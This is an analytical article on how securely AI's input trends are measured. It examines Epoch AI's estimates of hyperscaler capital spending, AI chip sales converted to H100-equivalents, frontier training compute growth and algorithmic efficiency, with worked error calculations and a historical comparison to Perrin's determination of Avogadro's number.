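# How Well AI's Input Trends Are Measured: Spending, Chips, Training Compute and Algorithmic Efficiency

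## The inputs to AI progress and what makes a measurement secure

The inputs to AI progress are money, chips, computation and algorithmic efficiency, all of which an outsider can, at least in principle, measure. Developers spend much of their money on specialised chips. A learning algorithm runs on these chips for weeks or months to fit a model to a large body of data. Better algorithms and better data produce better results from the same amount of computation. Forecasters rely on these inputs partly because they can be measured on the same scale for decades, while benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become less useful as models learn to pass them.

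The published figures for these inputs vary widely in quality. Some are audited, while others are based on press reports and an analyst's guess at how many chips a company used.

### From money to capability

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Much of the capex in AI comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest fleets of data centres, usually taken to be Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of chip spending buys.

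The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run, and for anyone who knows the hardware it follows from a product:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

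Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Estimation*, the manual for Epoch AI's database of models, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

Since the terms multiply, their growth rates multiply too. A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute when it is released (some studies take the top five, others the top ten). Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that running time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year over the same period, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 a year for more chips, faster chips and any gain in utilisation. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

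Training has two phases. Pre-training is the general phase on very large datasets, and post-training then shapes the model with feedback, reasoning tasks or selected examples. The model's capability depends on the algorithms and data as well as on the amount of training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a tenth of the training compute, its compute efficiency gain is 10. Some authors multiply that gain by the actual training compute and call the product effective compute.

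### Growth factors and doubling times

Authors quote the same growth in different units. With a growth factor of g a year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. For g = 5 that comes to 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The base-ten logarithm of g gives the growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is 0.7 for a factor of 5. Here are three of Epoch AI's headline rates from November 2026:

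| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The growth figures of 5 and 2.5 would be compatible even if they started from the same year. A developer can put a growing share of its chips into one run and keep them running longer, so the compute used in the largest runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while.

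Growth rates that sound similar produce very different totals within a few years. Rates of 4 and 5 times a year correspond to doubling times of 6.0 and 5.2 months, a gap that looks trivial, but over six years the first multiplies a quantity by about 4,100 and the second by about 15,600.

### Who stands behind the figure

Five questions help separate secure figures from shaky ones. Did someone accountable for the number disclose it? Do independent methods agree? Does the result hold under a different definition or time window? Is the error small compared with the growth? Did the trend correctly predict later data?

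Disclosure is the easiest to check. A listed company that misstates its capital expenditure has to answer to auditors, shareholders and a regulator. OpenAI never published the training compute of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, so nobody is accountable for that number in the same way. Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. The group labels its entries "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively, with 90% probability. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry.

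Even when accountability makes a total accurate, the total may include more than AI spending. A company's capex, for example, can cover warehouses and offices as well as AI chips.

### Why agreement between methods is evidence

There are two main ways to estimate a model's training compute. One is the hardware product above. The other is to count operations from the model's design. For standard language models, the count is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the amount of training data × the number of passes over it. A bad guess at utilisation affects only the hardware estimate, while a bad guess at the size of the dataset affects only the operation count. If the two estimates are close, both are probably roughly right.

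Philosophers of measurement have questioned whether agreement between measurements shows that they are accurate. Measurements are usually called precise if they are close to each other and accurate if they are close to the true value. Nobody can check a measurement against the true value independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that scientists can only compare inaccurate measurements with each other, and that a bias common to all of them would produce agreement on a wrong value. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy to the extent that the methods would have gone wrong in different ways.

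The standard case is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance (about 6 × 10^23). In the early 1900s physicists still argued over whether molecules were real. The French physicist Jean Perrin suspended microscopic grains in a liquid, counted how they thinned out with height, as air does, and got 7.05 × 10^23. Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* lists the other values available at the end of 1908. Work on the charge of the electron gave 4.3 to 9.6 × 10^23, calculations from heat radiation gave 6.1 and 7.7 × 10^23, and radioactivity gave 6.2 to 7.7 × 10^23. Perrin eventually described thirteen ways to determine the number.

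The agreement was convincing even though the values differed by as much as a factor of two, partly because Perrin thought that the height experiment could have produced anything from zero to infinity. Coko also stresses that the routes were independent in two ways. They relied on different theories, so no single false assumption could push them all the same way. And most of the researchers worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could hardly have tuned their answers to match. Philosophers still dispute the details. Robert Hudson argues that Perrin really trusted the height experiment and used it to calibrate the rest, in which case the agreement was weaker evidence than the usual story suggests. Perrin's value was also about 17% higher than the modern figure. Rough agreement was more than enough to show that molecules exist, but it did little to establish the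 second digit of the value.

AI figures seldom have that much independence. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute had recently grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in four groups: notable models, models in the top ten by compute when released, the largest language models, and the top models of leading companies. All four rates come from one database, so if it overstated the compute of every recent model, they would all rise together. Their agreement tests whether the result depends on how the group is defined, but it is little evidence that the underlying compute estimates are accurate. Epoch AI also infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores. It tells users to leave those entries out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

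### Changing the definition or the window

The growth rates in the same 2024 study depend on which models and years the analyst includes. For models in the running top ten, Epoch AI measured growth of 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2 after about 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3. Compute for notable language models as a group grew 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, but these models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Among the ten largest language models, growth after mid-2020 was about 5.0 times a year.

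Some choices matter much less. Epoch AI got nearly the same slope with the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Growth is fast under all of these choices, but some of them shift the estimate too much to support a claim like "4.2 rather than 5".

### Why a trend can be better known than its points

The trend across many models can be accurate to within 30% even if the estimate for a single model is off by a factor of ten, depending on how the errors behave.

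An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor does not change the growth rate. For example, if an analyst assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure was always 30%, every estimate is a third too high, but the ratio between any two models is still right. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line sits too high but has the correct slope.

Random errors in the estimates for individual models mostly average out when fitting a growth trend. If n models are spread evenly over T years and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, in orders of magnitude, the standard error of the trend's slope is about σ√12 / (T√n). With thirty models over six years, each estimate having a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, a true growth rate of 5 times a year would be measured as between about 3.9 and 6.4 nine times in ten. With ten models over two years,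 the range widens to between 1.4 and 18. Epoch AI's estimates show a similar pattern. It found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the last 27 months of that period, it found a rate of 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

Errors that drift over time are the most serious, because adding more models does not average them out. If the error changes by a factor of k over T years, it multiplies or divides the measured annual growth by k^(1/T). A threefold drift over six years gives a factor of 3^(1/6), or 1.20, so true growth of 5x per year would be measured as about 4.2x or 6.0x. With the same drift in one year, it would be measured as about 1.7x or 15x. The table applies the formula to the three error bands in Epoch AI's database, assuming the worst case, in which the whole error builds up between the start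 and end of the window.

| Drift in the error | Over one year | Over three years | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1.7 to 15 | 3.5 to 7.2 | 4.2 to 6.0 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5 to 50 | 2.3 to 11 | 3.4 to 7.3 |
| Factor of 31 | 0.2 to 155 | 1.6 to 16 | 2.8 to 8.9 |

(Each cell shows what a true growth rate of 5 times a year could read as.)

The training compute of the top five language models has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Growth over that period was clearly fast even if the measurement is off by a factor of 31, but an error that large could make a single year's growth look like a decline.

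Measurement error can drift for ordinary reasons. Among the 22 models for which it had utilisation figures, Epoch AI found utilisation rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year. If training compute were growing 5 times a year, an analyst who held utilisation fixed would estimate about 4.5. Post-training could cause a larger error. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column from a model's main training compute. If post-training went from almost nothing to half of all training compute in two years, a count that missed it would put the same fivefold growth at 3.5 times a year, and the chart would show a slowdown that never happened.

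### Predicting later data

Epoch AI tested its growth rates against the largest models of 2023. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That success is weaker than it looks because the data behind the rates already included GPT-4, and the GPT-4 figure is speculative. The study's estimates using only data from before GPT-3 ranged from 3.2 to 6.9, depending on the definition. Those rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

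Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, provides a fairer test. The 2024 study recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for future growth. Extending that growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4's release gives roughly 4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, near the lower end of that range.

### Disputes over direction, rate and definition

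People who call a figure "contested" may doubt that the quantity is rising at all, or they may accept the rise but dispute its rate. Training compute is clearly rising under every definition above, but its growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year since 2020, which longer records and better disclosure would narrow.

Eran Tal's dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), examines when disagreement between instruments is a sign of error and when it means that they measure different quantities under one name. Both are possible with algorithmic efficiency. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The whole interval is above 1, so the author is fairly sure that the compute needed is falling but very unsure how fast.

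Algorithmic efficiency is hard to define as a single number because the gain from a better method can depend on scale. Most estimates assume that a better method cuts the required compute by the same factor at every scale. The post describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Both figures can be correct, and more data would not reduce them to one, so anyone who quotes such a gain has to state the scale at which it holds.

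## Capital spending: audited totals, estimated AI share

Capital spending is better documented than any other input to AI. US law requires every public company to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), each quarter on Form 10-Q and each year on Form 10-K. Outside auditors examine the annual accounts in full but give the quarterly ones a lighter review, so the newest figures are slightly less reliable than the annual totals. But the company is legally liable for both, and the auditors could still catch a false quarterly figure at the end of the year.

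Measuring a company's capital spending requires two entries from its accounts, the cash it pays for property and equipment and its new finance leases. Finance leases are long leases that give a company most of the use of an asset in return for payments over several years. Little cash changes hands at signing, so counting only cash purchases misses equipment acquired this way.

### How companies define capex

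Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers do not all define capex the same way on their earnings calls, so adding up their headline figures mixes different quantities. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. Microsoft also counts new finance leases and equipment that it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds repayments on its existing finance leases to its cash purchases, instead of the value of new leases.

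Epoch AI therefore went back to the filings, which carry machine-readable labels, and summed cash purchases and new finance leases for all five companies. Meta does not label its new finance leases, so Epoch inferred them from changes in the leased assets on its books. Oracle's fiscal quarters don't line up with calendar quarters, so Epoch counts its September to November quarter as the fourth calendar quarter.

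A fit to the data from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025 gave growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66 to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* rounds the rate to 70%, puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars, and projects $770 billion for 2026 if the trend continues. When Epoch AI later counted only cash purchases, it again got about 70%, so the treatment of finance leases barely affects the long-run rate. Outsiders can check the work using the same public data, which Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* charts for the same five companies.

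### Spending in 2026 against the trend

In February 2026 Epoch AI projected capital spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At 72% growth a year, or about 14.5% a quarter, the trend reaches about $178 billion in the second quarter and $203 billion in the third.

*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the second quarter, 87% more than a year earlier. Third-quarter figures are available for four of them, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their total at over $210 billion, including finance leases: $78.7 billion for Amazon, $51.4 billion for Alphabet, $34.9 billion for Meta, and the rest for Microsoft. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn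 profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's own accounts show purchases of $51.355 billion, up from $23.953 billion a year earlier.

Oracle, the missing company, raised its annual capex figure to $50 billion in December 2025, according to CIO Dive. At that pace it would add about $12 billion a quarter.

A second count of the same four companies gives a lower total and a higher growth rate. CFi.CN's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, puts their third-quarter spending at $200.5 billion, up 108% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports growth of 84%. These rates imply year-earlier totals of about $96 billion for CFi.CN and $114 billion for Fitzgerald. CFi.CN does not define its total, but leaving out finance leases would produce this pattern if the companies leased more in 2025 than in 2026. The totals for the latest quarter differ by only 5%, but the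 growth rates differ by 24 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust any single year-on-year figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI's trend (five companies) | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | $155bn | $156bn (five companies, Epoch AI) |
| Second | $178bn | $182bn (five companies, Chen) |
| Third | $203bn | $201bn (CFi.CN) or over $210bn (Fitzgerald), both without Oracle |

With $12 billion added for Oracle, third-quarter spending is 5 to 9% above the trend. The trend has also predicted spending better than the companies' own plans. In January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a little over $640 billion in 2026. By October they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion, or roughly $770 to $790 billion with Oracle included.

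Epoch AI calculated that the companies' operating cash flow was growing by only about 23% a year, and that capex would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than they generated in operating cash flow. Alphabet covered its gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. Further growth in capex now depends on lenders and shareholders as well as on the companies' own plans.

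### A count of twenty companies

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks a wider group of 20 cloud and internet companies. Its *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) puts their capex at $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up 72% from a year earlier. Their capex over the latest four quarters was also 72% higher than over the previous four. Chen's figures imply capex of about $97 billion for the five largest operators in the second quarter, roughly 75% of Synergy's total.

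The match with Epoch AI's 72% is partly luck, since the two counts cover different periods. They also aren't independent in the way Perrin's methods were, because the same few large companies dominate both. Their agreement mainly shows that counting twenty companies instead of five makes little difference.

News reports can misstate good data. CIO Dive reported that Synergy's total reached $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025, "nearly tripling year over year". That would put the third quarter of 2024 at around $50 billion, but Synergy's own figures imply about $74 billion for the second quarter of 2024. The tripling probably covers the period since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

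### The share that is AI

No hyperscaler publishes how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon's total covers its shops and warehouses as well as its cloud business, AWS. By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 65% of Amazon's total (the 73% in Fitzgerald's text does not match these figures). Cloud spending also includes non-AI computing. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went to technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI, but gave no number.

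Epoch AI tried to get closer with Microsoft, which breaks down its physical assets by type every quarter. The method uses an accounting identity:

assets at the end = assets at the start + additions − retirements

The accounts record assets at their original purchase price, so wear and tear does not affect the total. If Microsoft replaces a server with another at the same price, the total stays the same. Growth in assets therefore leaves out most routine replacement and should track the AI build-out more closely than capex does. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft's assets grew by $68 billion, of which servers and other IT equipment made up 57% and buildings 39%.

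The 57% understates the share of Microsoft's spending that went on equipment, because servers wear out much sooner than buildings and account for most retirements. Epoch AI's figures imply that Microsoft retired about $13 billion of assets in those six months. If all of that was IT equipment, equipment made up about 64% of new purchases. Alphabet reported nearly the same split for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centres.

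Dividing spending into equipment and buildings does not separate AI from everything else, because some of the servers run email and databases, and many of the new buildings exist only to house AI chips. The analysis makes it very likely that new data centres dominate Microsoft's spending, but it does not show how much of that spending is for AI.

Nvidia's sales give a rough lower bound on AI's share of capital spending. Chen reports that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers was $48.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 26.8 cents for every dollar of the five operators' capex. Most of that money buys AI hardware. The ratio had fallen from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier, but this does not necessarily mean AI's share fell, because Nvidia's revenue excludes the AI chips Google designs itself and the buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' parts that AI data centres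 need.

AI's share can also be estimated by asking what the companies would have spent without the AI boom. Synergy found that the total revenue of its 20 companies had grown by an average of 10% a year. If ordinary capex had kept pace with revenue, it would have risen by a third in the three years after GPT-4's release. Actual capex quadrupled, so ordinary spending would make up a third of the new total and AI the other two thirds. If ordinary capex had doubled instead, AI's share would be half. The estimate is crude and depends on an assumption that nobody can check, but it does show that the growth would be hard to explain without AI.

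### What a dollar of capex buys

The same capex can buy very different amounts of computation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. The building may last decades, while Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. A company that constructs buildings for next year's chips spends heavily now but gets the computing power later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the nearly $700 billion that the hyperscalers were then expected to spend in 2026 goes to future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems. Late deliveries can also delay spending, and Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers of capacity were running late.

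The companies report capex in current dollars, without adjusting for inflation in the price of chips, memory, land or labour, so higher prices can raise capex without adding any computing power. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips, rose from 52% of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. That could reflect higher memory prices or more memory in each chip, and the percentages alone do not separate the two.

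### Leases, other companies and double counting

Epoch AI leaves out operating leases, which work more like ordinary renting, because the companies publish less detail about them. Its total therefore understates how much capacity the hyperscalers are adding.

A company's capex can leave out much of the spending on its data centres. Meta owns 20% of new data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are funding the remaining $33 billion or so, which will not appear in Meta's capex as the builders spend it. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own 20% would. Such arrangements are spreading. Epoch AI describes banks, insurers and private-credit funds paying for AI systems up front in return for a developer's promise of lease payments. If more construction moves to outside investors,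 hyperscaler capex could level off while the build-out continues.

The five-company figures also leave out SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, and the Chinese firms. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, adding ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's 2026 forecast of $957 billion, up 106%. The gap of nearly $200 billion between this and the five-company figures can't be taken as Chinese spending, since TrendForce may define capex differently.

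Adding the AI developers' spending to the hyperscalers' capex counts some chips twice. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, Microsoft correctly reports the purchase as capex, and OpenAI correctly counts the rent as compute spending.

### Commitments and spending

The largest figures in the news are often commitments to future spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together they equal about 21 quarters of capex at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At its current rate of spending, Anthropic would take more than 20 years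 to spend that much.

These contracts are good evidence of what the companies intend to do, but they run for many years and do not measure current spending. They also overlap, because about $121.3 billion of Anthropic's total is payable to Google's cloud business, and Google will need some of the equipment in its own commitments to deliver that service.

### Compute spending by OpenAI and Anthropic

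Until Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, figures for the leading AI developers came almost entirely from the press. For example, Epoch AI had to use a news report of Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections to estimate the company's 2025 spending.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the same quarter, so compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the company's costs.

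The quarterly accounts are unaudited, and the SEC does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. The figures are credible because the company is liable for them, as the hyperscalers are for theirs.

Even an exact figure for compute spending is a poor guide to how much compute was bought. About $5.0 billion of Anthropic's bill was for capacity under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Some of Anthropic's deals also appear in a supplier's filings. Techopedia found in SpaceX's share filing that Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute, and Anthropic confirmed the figure.

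OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through a leak, which the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts total costs at $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Dividing $50 billion by three gives roughly $17 billion for 2025, in line with the payments to Microsoft. This is only a rough check, since OpenAI may have paid Microsoft for other things and bought compute elsewhere.

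Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to larger companies and publish no separate accounts. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, OpenAI's about threefold, and hyperscaler capex 1.7-fold. These rates are compatible because the two developers started small and have been taking a growing share of the industry's capacity, which they cannot do forever. "AI spending" may refer to any of these three kinds of spending.

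### Which claims are secure

The largest hyperscalers' accounts show that their capex has grown by roughly 70% a year since 2023 and now exceeds $200 billion a quarter. It is nearly as certain that AI is the main reason. Without AI, these companies' ordinary capex would have had to quadruple in three years while their revenue grew by about 10% a year.

Any dollar figure for the hyperscalers' AI spending is an estimate. Whether AI accounts for half or two thirds of their capex depends on a guess about what they would have spent without it. Analysts' world totals depend on which companies they include and how they treat those companies' leases. Totals of a trillion dollars or more for 2027 are forecasts.

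## Chips sold and computing capacity installed

Chip makers report their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold, so analysts have to estimate the number from revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, makes these estimates for the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates are well supported for Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and weaker for the others.

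### From revenue to H100-equivalents

The estimate for each type of chip takes two steps:

chips sold = revenue from that type ÷ average price

computing power = chips sold × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which the company reports separately from networking sales. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. That includes some software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it is hardware.

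Nvidia does not consistently break this revenue down by chip, but it gives investors a good idea of the mix. Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's (Hopper), brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that fiscal year. Epoch AI estimates from press and analyst reports that the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, cost $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 300,000 chips.

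H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is now common in AI. A B200 has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so 300,000 B200s come to roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion can matter more than the number of chips sold. In 2024, Nvidia sold about a million H20s, a heavily weakened chip for the Chinese market. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they add about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

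To estimate the uncertainty in the number of chips, a program picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives 521,000 B200s sold in the first quarter of 2025, with an interval of 444,000 to 609,000. Most intervals in the database are wider, with the upper bound about twice the lower.

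An error in the assumed prices would affect the estimated growth rate only if the error changed over time. Epoch AI assumes that the average price of an H100 or H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, but its small sample of public list prices for H100 servers shows no clear trend. If the prices customers paid were actually flat, the method would overstate the growth in sales of these chips by about 10% a year.

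### Why Nvidia's figures are firmer

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's Blackwell figure is 15% below Huang's, but its Hopper figure is above his, so its combined total in H100-equivalents is only about 7% lower. The comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had already raised its H100 price range partly to fit Huang's numbers.

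Google's chips, called TPUs, take several more steps to estimate. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives say custom processors make up 65 to 70% of its AI chip revenue, which would be $8 to $8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that came from Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 to $7.5 billion from Google.

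No one publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of its parts and applies an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860. Epoch AI's median price for the v7, the newest TPU in the model, is $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

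Epoch AI had no such revenue data for Amazon. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and it noted in its table that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. A few weeks later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The estimate for Amazon was far too high, but the error hardly affects the world total, because the extra 1.1 million chips amount to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 6% of what Nvidia alone had sold by then.

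For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China. It tells users not to take the uncertainty intervals on its Huawei estimates too literally.

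### From 3.3 times a year to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023.

This looks like a slowdown during 2026, but most of the difference comes from the choice of years. The January table lists sales by quarter, so anyone can add up the rows and calculate the growth over other periods:

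| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales, January estimate | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Quarterly sales, from the January table | End of 2022 to end of 2023 | 5.9× |
| Quarterly sales, from the January table | First quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.6× |
| All chips sold to date, from the January table | Year to September 2025 | 3.3× |
| Quarterly sales, October estimate | Since 2024 | 2.5× |

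Fitting a line through every quarter since the start of 2024, instead of comparing the first and last, gives growth of 2.7. Both methods show that growth since 2024 was already well below 3.3 in the January data. Newer quarters and corrected estimates account for only the last small drop to 2.5. The January interval excluded 2.5 because Epoch AI calculated it assuming one steady rate for the whole period, and growth had been far from steady.

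The January article also described its result as growth in total capacity, although it was calculated from new sales. The total stock happened to grow at the same rate, 3.3 times in the year to September 2025, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million H100-equivalents. The stock was still small because relatively little had been bought before the 2023 surge, so a year of heavy buying could more than triple it. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will approach that rate too. It has already slowed to 2.6 times over the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the group's recent findings.

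Some of the growth in the longer series comes from companies joining it. AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the January table only in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's notes put their share of chip production at less than 10% at that point and the effect on the growth rate as probably minimal. But the table itself gives them about a quarter of that quarter's computing power. Without them, growth from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 falls from 3.9 to 3.6 times a year. (Both rates are above 3.3 because they start just before the surge.)

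Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next one, Rubin, by July 2026. Broadcom, by contrast, shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, and their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. A single product launch can change the figures that much, so a few quarters of data are weak evidence about the trend.

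### Evidence from buildings and electricity

Because large data centres are hard to hide, Epoch AI can use satellite images and permits to track their construction, power use and computing capacity. The results give a lower bound on the number of chips that does not depend on revenue or prices.

Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's own statements to estimate that two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which was consistent with the company-wide total of 1.4 million that Amazon later announced. Estimating the total from the two campuses was harder. Epoch AI guessed that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips and that these campuses held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's. The resulting estimate was 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If both the site estimates and Amazon's total are right, the two campuses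 held nearly three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, close to the top of the range that those guesses allow.

The largest sites have grown faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 300,000 at Amazon's Indiana campus in June 2025. The record can grow faster than the world total because companies can concentrate more of their chips at one site.

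A wider dataset from Epoch AI, first called AI Supercomputers and now GPU Clusters, lists more than 500 systems. It covered only about 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing performance in early 2025, because many owners do not disclose their systems. That is enough to study the size and ownership of known systems. But the dataset's total could rise just because researchers found more existing systems, so it is a poor check on growth in the world's capacity.

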